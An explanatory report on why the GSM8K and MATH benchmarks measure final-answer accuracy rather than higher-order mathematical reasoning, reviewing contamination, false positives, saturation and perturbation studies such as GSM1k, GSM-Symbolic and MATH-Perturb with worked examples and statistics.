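# Why GSM8K and MATH Do Not Measure Higher-Order Mathematical Reasoning, and What Has Been Proposed Instead

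## What a mathematics benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. GSM8K and MATH were the standard benchmarks for mathematical reasoning in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, from 2021 until the best models scored near the maximum on both. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, which contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, which contains 12,500 problems from US high-school competitions, ranging from prealgebra to precalculus at five levels of difficulty.

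Models now do very well on both GSM8K and MATH, but researchers disagree about what the scores mean. People often cite them as evidence of general mathematical reasoning, which includes proving results, understanding why they hold and having new ideas. Neither benchmark grades these abilities directly, because both check only the final answer.

### From prompt to percentage

The tester gives the model a problem as text (the prompt), usually with an instruction to put the answer in a fixed form. The model writes out a solution, and a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the answer key. The model's accuracy is the percentage of problems where its answer matches the key. This method is called final-answer scoring because it checks only the number or expression at the end, not the reasoning that led to it.

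Picking out the answer is tricky. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) describes a program that searches GSM8K solutions for several formats in order of priority, including the benchmark's own answer marker, a boxed number, the words "the answer is" and the last number in the text. MATH solutions put the answer inside a box command from the typesetting language LaTeX, so the program reads the box and uses algebra software to test whether its contents equal the key. Hendrycks and colleagues originally standardized the answers and compared them as strings of characters, so that 0.5 counted as 1/2, and 4(x + 1)(x − 1) as 4(x − 1)(x + 1).

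Rules like these still reject some correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) gives the example of an interval that a checker can reject because the model wrote ∞ where the key has +∞. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), one rule-based checker accepted almost no wrong answers but rejected about 5% of right ones on MATH and 14% on another collection. Errors at this stage mostly lower scores.

The marking program gives no credit for the written solution, though the model needs it to answer accurately. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model to answer GSM8K problems without intermediate steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Marking only the final answer is normal practice well beyond mathematics. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching against a key at least in part,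 and 40.7% used nothing else.

### One sum, four abilities

A pupil can add the ten terms of 1 + 3 + 5 + ... + 19 one at a time, or multiply the number of terms by the average of the first and last. Both methods give 100. Procedural competence is the ability to carry out a known method like these correctly on a familiar kind of problem. This is not trivial for a machine. *L0-Reasoning Bench* (Sun, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) had models trace simple computer programs step by step, and every model tested did worse as the traces grew longer.

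Symbolic derivation means reaching a general formula or result by valid steps on symbols rather than on particular numbers. For example, the sum of the first n odd numbers is S = 1 + 3 + ... + (2n − 1), for any n. If we write the same sum backwards underneath and add the two rows column by column, each of the n columns comes to 2n, so 2S = 2n² and S = n².

Someone can follow those steps without knowing why the sums are squares. They are squares because n² − (n − 1)² = 2n − 1, so the nth odd number is the gap between one square and the next. A person who knows this can tell what happens when the terms change. Ten odd numbers starting from 3 give 120, one short of a square, because the first gap, 1, is missing. The even numbers 2 + 4 + ... + 2n give n(n + 1), which always falls strictly between the neighbouring squares n² and (n + 1)². This is theoretical understanding, which means knowing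 what a concept or theorem says, when it applies, and why it fails when one drops a condition.

A solver can also find the answer by drawing dots. Three dots placed in an L shape around a single dot make a two-by-two square, and five more placed around that make a three-by-three square. Each successive odd number of dots forms the border that completes the next square. The original question does not mention squares or drawing, so a solver who thinks of the picture unprompted shows creative insight, which means finding an approach that the problem does not suggest and that the solver was not taught for it. The second condition matters because the picture is ancient and appears in many textbooks. A language model that produces it today is very probably reproducing it from its training data, so the example is useless as a test of creative insight, though it illustrates the idea.

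In this report, higher-order reasoning refers collectively to theoretical understanding, symbolic derivation and creative insight. These abilities are connected to each other and to procedural knowledge. *Towards Generalizable Representations of Mathematical Strategies* (2026) notes in its account of school algebra that education research treats procedural and conceptual knowledge as helping each other develop.

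Other authors define higher-order reasoning differently. Many use Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that ranks thinking skills from remembering, understanding and applying up to analysing, evaluating and creating. *THiNK* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) follows it and so counts understanding as a lower-order skill. *HOLogicBench* (2026) takes the term from formal logic, where it means reasoning about rules and procedures themselves. *STEMVerse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to sort more than 20,000 existing science and mathematics problems by Bloom level, including problems from GSM8K and a 500-problem sample of MATH. Applying and analysing were the largest groups in every discipline. By Bloom's taxonomy, then, a good share of these problems are already higher-order, and authors can disagree about them simply because they define the term differently.

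### The same mark for everyone

Suppose a benchmark includes the question "What is 1 + 3 + ... + 19?", with 100 as the correct answer. The pupil who adds the numbers, the solver who derives n² and substitutes n = 10, the one who can explain the gaps between squares, and the one who thought of the dots all get the same mark. So does a solver who works out that the first three totals are 1, 4 and 9, guesses that the pattern continues, and writes 100. Asking for the general formula does not help much, because the guesser will write n² and get full marks.

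Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe traits such as personality directly. Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. They judge GSM8K to be generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but see a problem when readers extend the result to logical reasoning in general. Only about half of the benchmarks they reviewed came with any argument for their validity.

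Later readers claimed more for GSM8K and MATH than the papers that introduced them did. Cobbe and colleagues presented GSM8K as a probe of "informal reasoning ability". Hendrycks and colleagues had a more ambitious aim for MATH, which was to test the ability to analyse a problem, pick a promising heuristic from many and chain heuristics together. They contrasted this with plug-and-chug calculation. Neither paper said that a high score would show an ability to prove theorems.

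### Four ways a score can mislead

A high score can mislead if the model has seen the problems before, learned the method by rote, or reached the right answers through faulty reasoning. It can also mislead if top scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between strong models.

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. A model trained on the line "1 + 3 + ... + 19 = 100" can write 100 without doing the addition. Developers train models on enormous amounts of web text, and public benchmarks also circulate on the web. Bean and colleagues think contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 283 benchmarks in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* and named inflated scores from contamination as one of three major problems.

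An experiment in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how many benchmark problems a model might answer from recall. The researchers had a small model answer competition problems without writing any working, and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. One benchmark was the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct answer about 6% of the time. The researchers think memorisation probably contributed. The result does not rule out some quick calculation inside the model, and many of the near misses were numbers of a plausible size for the problem.

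A model can learn by rote even if no test problems have leaked into its training data. After training on thousands of problems of one type, it can learn the method for that type and apply it to new problems. Educators have long distinguished this kind of learning from mathematical reasoning in pupils. The framework in *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) separates "procedures without connections", which are algorithmic and aim at correct answers, from "doing mathematics", where there is no rehearsed method to follow. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, concludes that models have perfected solving word problems without making sense of them, which students are also good at. In such cases the score reflects real procedural competence, and it is a mistake to read more into it.

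Researchers call a right answer with faulty reasoning a false positive. Cobbe and colleagues noted in 2021 that some GSM8K solutions would be false positives. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions line by line. The readers found skipped essential steps, misread concepts, and errors in logic and calculation in solutions that reached the correct answer. For the one model the researchers followed across three benchmarks, the false-positive rate rose with difficulty and was lowest on MATH.

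Mang and colleagues sorted such flaws into six types. One is the error of the guesser with the three squares, where the model checks n = 1, 2 and 3 and states that the rule holds for all n. Another is numerical coincidence, as when a solver crosses out the sixes in 16/64 and happens to get the correct answer, 1/4. The most common type, with 34 of the 131 flaws they counted, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. Their small model was trained with a reward based only on correct final answers. Given 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem, it produced a correct answer backed by sound reasoning for only 26.7% of the problems, 31.2 percentage points below its score when only final answers were checked.

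Stronger models were less likely to reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. On 32 problems where every correct answer from the small model had been a false positive, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, compared with 12 of 25 for the smaller o4-mini. Both models date from 2025, and the problems were chosen to be ones where models easily go wrong, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

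A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the expected statistical error in that gap. Values near 1 mean that the leaders are indistinguishable. On a test of 1,000 problems where the best model scores 97% and the fifth-best scores 95%, the expected error is about 4.9 points, so R is about 0.41 and the index is about 0.85. If the fifth-best model scores 80%, the index drops below 0.01.

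By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied were highly saturated. That count depends on a cautious choice to replace the number of problems in a test with its square root, so that a test of 1,000 problems is treated as if it had about 32. Using the full size leaves the ranking of benchmarks much the same but moves most of them into a different band. Akhtar and colleagues also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the leading models have similar scores well below the maximum and a new kind of model may still do better. They add that if a test was valid, saturation means that models have mastered the task, so it is not in itself a defect.

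### A test that misses an ability, and a model that lacks it

None of this shows that models lack higher-order reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 MATH problems to a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Working by hand for an hour, the medallist got 18 right and missed the other two because of arithmetic errors. We can judge how inventive this person is from the medals, but hardly at all from the 90% score.

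You can show that a benchmark fails to measure insight by finding a way to get full marks without it. Showing that a model lacks insight requires testing it on problems that demand insight, seeing it fail, and ruling out other causes, such as a misread answer format. Li and colleagues warn that when leaderboards report one accuracy figure per benchmark, people may mistake the limits of a task for the limits of a capability.

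*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) classifies the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before answering mathematics problems. Depending on the model, 26.9% to 44.2% of the steps apply known methods, and almost none are classed as creating. The near absence of creating may reflect the problems rather than the models, because problems that can be solved with a known method require very little of it. A good mathematician's notes on the same problems might have much the same profile. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need problems that nobody can solve by applying a method they already know.

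## GSM8K and its altered copies

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI made GSM8K easy on purpose. They wanted problems that used elementary mathematics but that the best language models of 2021 still got wrong, so that researchers could study where multi-step reasoning broke down. They thought MATH was too hard for this because models did so badly on it that progress would be difficult to measure. Other researchers have since re-tested models on new problems in the same style, on copies with different names and numbers, and on copies with a distracting clause. Some of them concluded that language models cannot really reason. The evidence from most of the copies is too weak to support that conclusion, and much of it comes from models of 2024 or earlier.

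### Paid writers and a worked problem

Freelancers hired through Upwork wrote the first thousand GSM8K problems and solutions, and the data-labelling company Surge AI then supplied writers for the rest. Writers could start from sample questions generated by GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. The researchers told them not to reuse a setting or template, and used software to flag problems that were too similar. Workers then re-solved every problem, and the researchers fixed or discarded those where the answers disagreed. In a second check on a smaller sample, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems, and the researchers took this as the share with serious errors or ambiguities. The finished dataset has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems.

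In one sample problem, Mrs. Lim gets 68 gallons of milk from her cows yesterday morning and 82 in the evening. This morning she gets 18 gallons fewer than yesterday morning. She sells some of the milk and has 24 gallons left. At $3.50 a gallon, how much did she earn? The solution takes four steps:

- This morning's milk is 68 − 18 = 50 gallons.
- The total is 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 gallons.
- She sold 200 − 24 = 176 gallons.
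- She earned 176 × $3.50 = $616.

The hard part is reading the problem correctly. A solver has to notice that "fewer" refers to yesterday morning rather than the evening, and that 24 gallons is what remains rather than what she sold. The rest is arithmetic, and the solver doesn't need to understand a theorem, derive a general formula or find an unexpected approach.

The answer keys contain mistakes, so a model can reason correctly and still be marked wrong. In another of the three sample problems in the 2021 paper, six people at a party start with 36 sodas. Three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which makes 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 and leaves 14. The published solution adds a stray 3, gets 25 and gives the answer as 11.

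Early scores were low. A version of GPT-3 with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got 20.6% when it wrote out its working, even with a calculator. From the trend across model sizes, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80%, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 had. By 2024 Google's Gemma 2 scored 85% with nine billion. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) noted in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that reported scores for top models were over 95% by June of that year. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) measured 97.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, on a set of GSM8K originals. If nearly 2% of the problems are faulty, scores can hardly go any higher.

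### Fresh problems of matched difficulty

A model might score 95% on GSM8K because it can solve the problems or because it has already seen them. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tried to separate these explanations by commissioning a new set of problems called GSM1k. In one problem, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24 from the trade, so Lee must sell at $40 + $24 ÷ 6 = $44 a share.

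People wrote all the new problems without help from language models. The researchers started with 2,108 drafts and kept those where a second person, who had not seen the intended answer, reached the same result. After a further audit, they dropped 170 more so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205 problems. They kept the set private to stop it from leaking into training data.

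The comparison only works if GSM8K and GSM1k are equally hard, and the checks on this were unusually good. Nineteen people tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of groups of five, and they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen others solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models whose training data is older than GSM8K also scored about the same on both.

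Some models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8%. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral did worse at almost every size. The strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it was not simply repeating memorized answers.

Leaked test problems probably explain part of the gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.36. But the Llemma models had barely any gap despite having a few GSM8K problems in their training data, and a Mistral model with specialised mathematical training had a large gap but showed little sign of having memorised the text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also gather training data that resembles a benchmark,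 or release whichever version of a model scores best on it.

GSM1k results are good evidence that the leading models of 2024 could solve grade-school word problems they had never seen. But its problems require no more higher-order reasoning than GSM8K's, so it cannot measure that ability.

### New names, new numbers and an irrelevant clause

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took a different approach. The team, at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. One of their problems, about the price of a phone call, would look like this as a template:

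> A phone booth charges *a* dollars a minute for the first *m* minutes and *b* dollars a minute after that. How much does a call of *t* minutes cost?

The answer is am + b(t − m) when t is greater than m. With the original values of a = 0.6, b = 0.5, m = 10 and t = 60, the call costs $6 + $25 = $31. With a = 0.8, b = 0.4, m = 15 and t = 45, it costs $12 + $12 = $24. A solver who understands the first version should be able to solve the second.

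The researchers also made harder versions by adding clauses. One added clause drops the price again, to $0.30 per minute after 25 minutes, so the original call costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24. Another adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which lowers the total to $18.

The best-known variant is called NoOp, a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. It adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

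The table gives percentage scores for some of the 25 models in the study. The last three columns are averages over 50 versions of the 100 problems. The two o1 models were OpenAI's first reasoning models.

| Model | Originals | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
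| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. They hypothesised that language models copy patterns of steps from their training data and are not capable of "genuine logical reasoning". In their results, GPT-4o's score barely changed on the versions with new names and numbers, and o1-mini's rose by 1.5 points, although they wrote that every model did worse.

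### How much of this is noise?

A score on 100 problems is imprecise. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, the standard error of its score is

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points. The same model could easily get 87 on one set of 100 problems and 93 on another. About one time in twenty it would land more than 6 points away from 90.

Mirzadeh and colleagues thought it notable that a model's scores varied so much across the 50 versions of the test. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. But the highest and lowest of 50 random scores typically lie about 4.5 standard errors apart. At Gemma's average of 79% on 100 questions, the standard error is about 4 points, so chance alone would give a gap of about 18 points. The real gap is smaller, probably because all 50 versions use the same 100 templates, and the model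 gets some of them nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

The other claim is that scores fell significantly from the originals to the copies. The researchers tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the original score, but treated the original score as exact. For o1-preview, the average of the new scores has a standard error of about 0.26 points, so by this test the drop of 3.3 points is nearly 13 standard errors. But the original score of 96% comes from only 100 problems and has a standard error of about 2 points. When we include that error, the drop is about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 2. Gemma's drop of 7.9 points is still significant by the same calculation.

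Desi Ivanova and two co-authors made a similar objection. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under those assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. In their view, someone who truly understands a problem either can or cannot solve it, rather than having a 90% chance of solving it, and renaming the characters should make no difference. This reasonably describes a perfect reasoner, but it is a harsh test of whether a model reasons at all, because people who understand a problem also make slips. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this but believe such slips are very rare on problems this simple.

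### The statistical re-evaluation

The most thorough reply comes from Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They re-ran 20 of the 25 models on the original problems and the 5,000 copies with new names and numbers. For each model, they fitted the equation

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁V + uᵢ,

where p is the chance of a correct answer and V is 0 for an original and 1 for a copy. The term uᵢ allows each template i to have its own difficulty, so that 50 versions of one hard problem do not count as 50 independent pieces of evidence. If β₁ is negative, the model does worse on copies. To see how far chance could move β₁, the researchers re-fitted the equation 2,000 times on random selections of the templates.

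Of the 20 models, 8 showed a statistically significant change. At a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one, so the effect is real for some models. The other 12 may also have been affected, because with only 100 original problems this method would miss most small drops.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the copies contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range of numbers did not increase much. They measured the size of the numbers in each problem by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. A problem with the numbers 44 and 58 gets 3.4, and one with 144 and 158 gets 4.4. When they added this measure to the equation, the difference between originals and copies was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For those four, arithmetic with larger numbers may account for much of the drop.

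The original study contains evidence for this. Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% of the calculations it wrote out right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the copies. If errors are independent, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points over four calculations. Gemma's score fell by 7.9 points, so arithmetic errors could explain part of the drop but not most of it.

The results also depended on the format of the prompt. The standard GSM8K prompt includes eight solved problems. Długosz and colleagues rewrote these examples in four ways: in slightly different wording, under headings such as "Given" and "To find", and as two kinds of Python code that a computer then ran. For five of the eight models, the difference between originals and copies was no longer significant in any of the four formats. For Phi-2, it persisted in both prose formats but disappeared when a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests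 that this model mostly had trouble calculating. Llama 3 8B often gave no answer when the examples had an unfamiliar layout. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which the researchers found no better explanation than the copying of learned patterns.

The researchers say these explanations are guesses based on the models' behaviour, and nobody looked inside the models to check them. All 20 models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and have fewer than 30 billion parameters. The study does not include GPT-4o, the o1 models or anything newer. It undermines the general claim that language models fail when the numbers in a problem change, but it does not establish how often stronger models fail in this way.

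In Kutakh's more recent experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97.9% on originals and 96.6% on altered copies across 1,000 pairs. In 18 pairs it solved only the original, and in 5 it solved only the copy. The pairs come from only 100 templates, so each original appears about ten times, and a drop of 1.3 points is about what difficulty with a single template would cause.

### Does the NoOp result survive?

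Długosz and colleagues did not re-test NoOp, so their criticism does not apply to it directly. Sampling error cannot explain the drops in NoOp scores either. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4%. Even if each figure came from a single test of 100 problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points. The drops are about six and three times that, which shows that irrelevant clauses did mislead the best models in 2024.

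It is less clear what this shows about their reasoning, because some of the problems are ambiguous. In one, a customer buys 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins, if the customer plans to donate 3 loaves and 2 muffins. The intended answer is $90 − $30 = $60. Both o1 models left out the donated food and answered $63 − $24 = $39. A person might well do the same, assuming the donation is relevant. Mistakes on the kiwi problem are much harder to excuse, but the overall scores count both kinds of mistake together.

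Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause. These examples should have made the necessary steps obvious, but they did not help several of the models, including Llama 3 8B. That result is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the question. Some weaker models, however, improved a lot.

Results from 2025 models suggest that the weakness has shrunk but not disappeared. *SMART* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant text to problems from several benchmarks, including GSM8K. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 93.5% to 87.6%, and GPT-4.1 from 59.3% to 41.2%. GPT-4.1's starting score is strangely low for such problems, which makes its result hard to interpret. The drops are not directly comparable with those on NoOp, which used different problems and distractions. Altering the numbers instead lowered Claude's score to 62.7%.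 Claude also lost about 40 points on a separate task that contained only the calculations, which again suggests difficulty with arithmetic.

A model that subtracts the small kiwis has misunderstood the problem in the everyday sense, which matters to anyone who relies on the model. But even a perfect NoOp score would not show higher-order reasoning, because a model can avoid this mistake without understanding why a theorem holds.

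### Marking solutions instead of writing them

*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the GSM8K task from solving problems to grading solutions. The model is given a problem with a step-by-step solution and must decide whether the solution is correct. If it is wrong, the model must identify the first faulty step and explain the mistake. The benchmark has 2,999 problem-solution pairs, and 1,571 of the solutions are wrong. A small language model generated all the solutions, and trained annotators marked them by hand.

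About half of the problems are ordinary GSM8K questions. In one, a buyer purchases 5 phones at $700 each, hands over $4,000, and the task is to find the change. Other problems require writing a computer program, or working backwards from the $500 change to the amount handed over. One sample solution to the ordinary version ends with the line $3,500 − $4,000 = $500. The subtraction is the wrong way round but the answer is right, so scoring only the final answer would miss the error.

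Zeng and colleagues' score combines three results. The first is a correlation for the model's verdicts on whether solutions are correct, which is 0 for a model that approves everything. WizardMath, a model with specialised mathematical training, came close to doing so, approving 99.3% of the correct solutions and rejecting only 0.5% of the wrong ones. The second result is the share of wrong solutions where the model finds the first error, and the third is the share where it also explains that error. The published scores match weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which for o1-preview give 0.2 × 86.6 + 0.3 × 68.3 + 0.5 × 65.7 = 70.7.

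That was the best score, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo at 50.5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo at 22.6, so the task separated models much more clearly than GSM8K did. Several models trained specially on mathematics scored close to zero. Zeng and colleagues see this as a sign of superficial learning, but many of these models did not follow the instructions and solved the problem again instead, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have found the errors.

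To find the first wrong step in a solution, a model must follow someone else's reasoning and judge each step, which solving a problem does not require. This is closer to theoretical understanding than getting the right answer is. However, the mathematics is still grade-school arithmetic, and a model can often reach the right verdict by solving the problem itself and comparing answers.

### Four stages of problem solving

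In *How to Solve It*, the mathematician George Pólya divided problem solving into understanding the problem, making a plan, carrying it out and looking back. Hou and colleagues based their benchmark on these stages. They took 2,000 problems from seven collections, including GSM8K, MATH and the AIME competition, and made four extra tasks from each problem.

One problem says that Chris is 4, Ben is twice as old as Chris and Caroline is three times as old as Ben. In the understanding stage, the model must list the goal, the known facts and any irrelevant information. In the planning stage, it translates the problem into a formal language, and the program Z3 solves it. In the calculation stage, it gets only "c = 4, b = 2c, a = 3b" and must find a. In the looking-back stage, it gets a solution with a planted error, such as 8 × 3 = 36, and must name the type of error and correct it. A model passes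 a problem only if it passes all four stages.

Among the 22 models, OpenAI's o3 had the highest pass rate, at 64.9%, although it answered 91.4% of the original problems correctly. GPT-5 passed 61.2% and answered 94.5% correctly. On 23% of the problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right answer but failed to produce a correct formal version. When Hou and colleagues gave Claude a correct solution to translate, it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 74% when it had only the problem, so the formal language was not the main obstacle.

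Much of the gap between passing and answering comes from the last stage, looking back, so the gap does not prove that models reach right answers without understanding them. GPT-5 scored 67% on that stage and 93% or higher on the other three. The planted errors include swapping two sentences, repeating a sentence and inserting one from another solution, and a model has to name the type of change before it can attempt a correction. Someone who understands the mathematics perfectly could overlook a repeated sentence, since it makes nothing false. The prompts may also have lowered some scores. GPT-4.1 got only 45.7% on the bare calculations, perhaps because it was told to give just the final answer and skipped the working.

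Splitting a problem into stages can help locate a weakness, such as poor planning or poor arithmetic, but it does not make the problem require deeper reasoning. Hou and colleagues also left out problems that they could not easily express in the formal language, including those that ask for a greatest common divisor or the largest value in a set. A solver can turn each remaining problem into a short list of equations and work through them.

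## MATH and problems where the learned method fails

A GSM8K problem is nearly solved once it has been turned into equations, but the hard part of a MATH problem often comes after that. The best models of 2021 solved fewer than 7% of MATH problems, and by 2025 the leading ones solved more than 90%. Models may have learned to reason about mathematics, or they may only have learned the methods that school competitions reuse. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tries to determine which by making small changes to MATH problems so that the usual method no longer works. Nearly every model did much worse on the changed problems. But those problems are also harder, so the models' mistakes are better evidence than the size of the drop.

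### What MATH tests that GSM8K does not

MATH stands for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics, where a heuristic is a rule of thumb for finding a solution. It has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems in seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, and precalculus. Level 1 problems are about as hard as the first questions on the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, and AIME problems are level 5. Hendrycks and colleagues write that most of the problems cannot be solved by simply applying standard school methods.

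In one of them, a and b are positive numbers with a > b and ab = 8, and the task is to find the smallest possible value of (a² + b²)/(a − b). The trick is to write a² + b² as (a − b)² + 2ab, which is (a − b)² + 16. The expression then becomes

(a − b) + 16/(a − b).

These two terms are positive and their product is 16. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so the answer is 8, which occurs when a − b = 4.

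The algebra is easy once the solver thinks of the rewriting, but many other rewritings lead nowhere. GSM8K has no problems like this. MATH therefore tests the choice of a method and some symbolic manipulation, as well as a much wider range of knowledge than GSM8K. Its grading still checks only the boxed answer, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 8 on this problem through a series of invalid inequalities.

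However, the rewriting need not require creative insight. All the training problems come with worked solutions, and Hendrycks and colleagues expected models to learn heuristics from them, so a model may only need to recognise when a familiar trick applies.

### A forecast of slow progress

The first language models tested on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. On a short test, a student who disliked mathematics got 40% and an olympiad medallist got 90%. One GPT-2 model got only about 40% even when the researchers showed it the whole solution except the final answer.

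Making GPT-2 fifteen times larger raised its accuracy on MATH only from 5.4% to 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, more than 5 × 10²³ times as many as GPT-3 had. They concluded that progress would require new algorithms, not just larger models.

*RIMO* (Chen, Qin and Shu, 2025) lists scores of 90.5% for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 91.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The forecast was badly wrong about how soon scores would rise, but the warning about size has held up rather well, since a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, far smaller than GPT-3, scored 89.5%, which GPT-3 could not reach.

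Models now benefit much more from writing out their steps than they did in 2021. That year, doing so lowered GPT-2's score on MATH from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because an early mistake led to errors in later steps. Hendrycks and colleagues predicted that writing out steps would help once models made fewer such mistakes, and reasoning models now rely on it. In the 2021 experiments, extra training on millions of exercises also helped a small model about as much as making it 130 times larger.

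The best models' MATH scores are now too close together to rank them reliably. The leaderboard site CodeSOTA lists seven entries between 97.3% and 98.2% on a 500-problem sample. The standard error of a single score in that range is about 0.6 points, so their order is weak evidence of which model is better.

High scores on MATH also do not carry over reliably to harder competitions. Chen and colleagues rewrote 335 olympiad problems to have whole-number answers. The small DeepSeek model solved 15.8% of them and GPT-4o solved 33.4%, although GPT-4o had scored only 64.9% on MATH. Different settings may have contributed to this result, since Chen and colleagues turned off random sampling, whereas Huang and colleagues ran the DeepSeek-R1 series with the moderate randomness recommended for it.

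### One function, three denominators

Huang and colleagues, at Princeton and Google, started with 279 level-5 problems from MATH. Twelve PhD students wrote a simple and a hard variant of each problem, changing the text as little as possible. The method that solves the original problem also solves the simple variant but fails on the hard one. Both variants have new answers, so reciting the original answer doesn't help a model.

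One original problem asks for the range of

y = (x² + 3x + 2)/(x + 1),

meaning all the values that y can take. The numerator factors into (x + 1)(x + 2), so the x + 1 cancels and leaves y = x + 2. Since x cannot be −1, which would mean dividing by zero, y cannot be 1. The range is every number except 1.

The simple version has x + 2 as the denominator, which cancels and leaves y = x + 1. Since x cannot be −2, the range is every number except −1.

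In the hard version the denominator is x, and nothing cancels. Dividing each term by x gives

y = x + 3 + 2/x.

When x is positive, x and 2/x have a product of 2, so their sum is at least 2√2 and y is at least 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83. When x is negative, the same argument shows that y is at most 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17. The range is every real number except those strictly between these two values.

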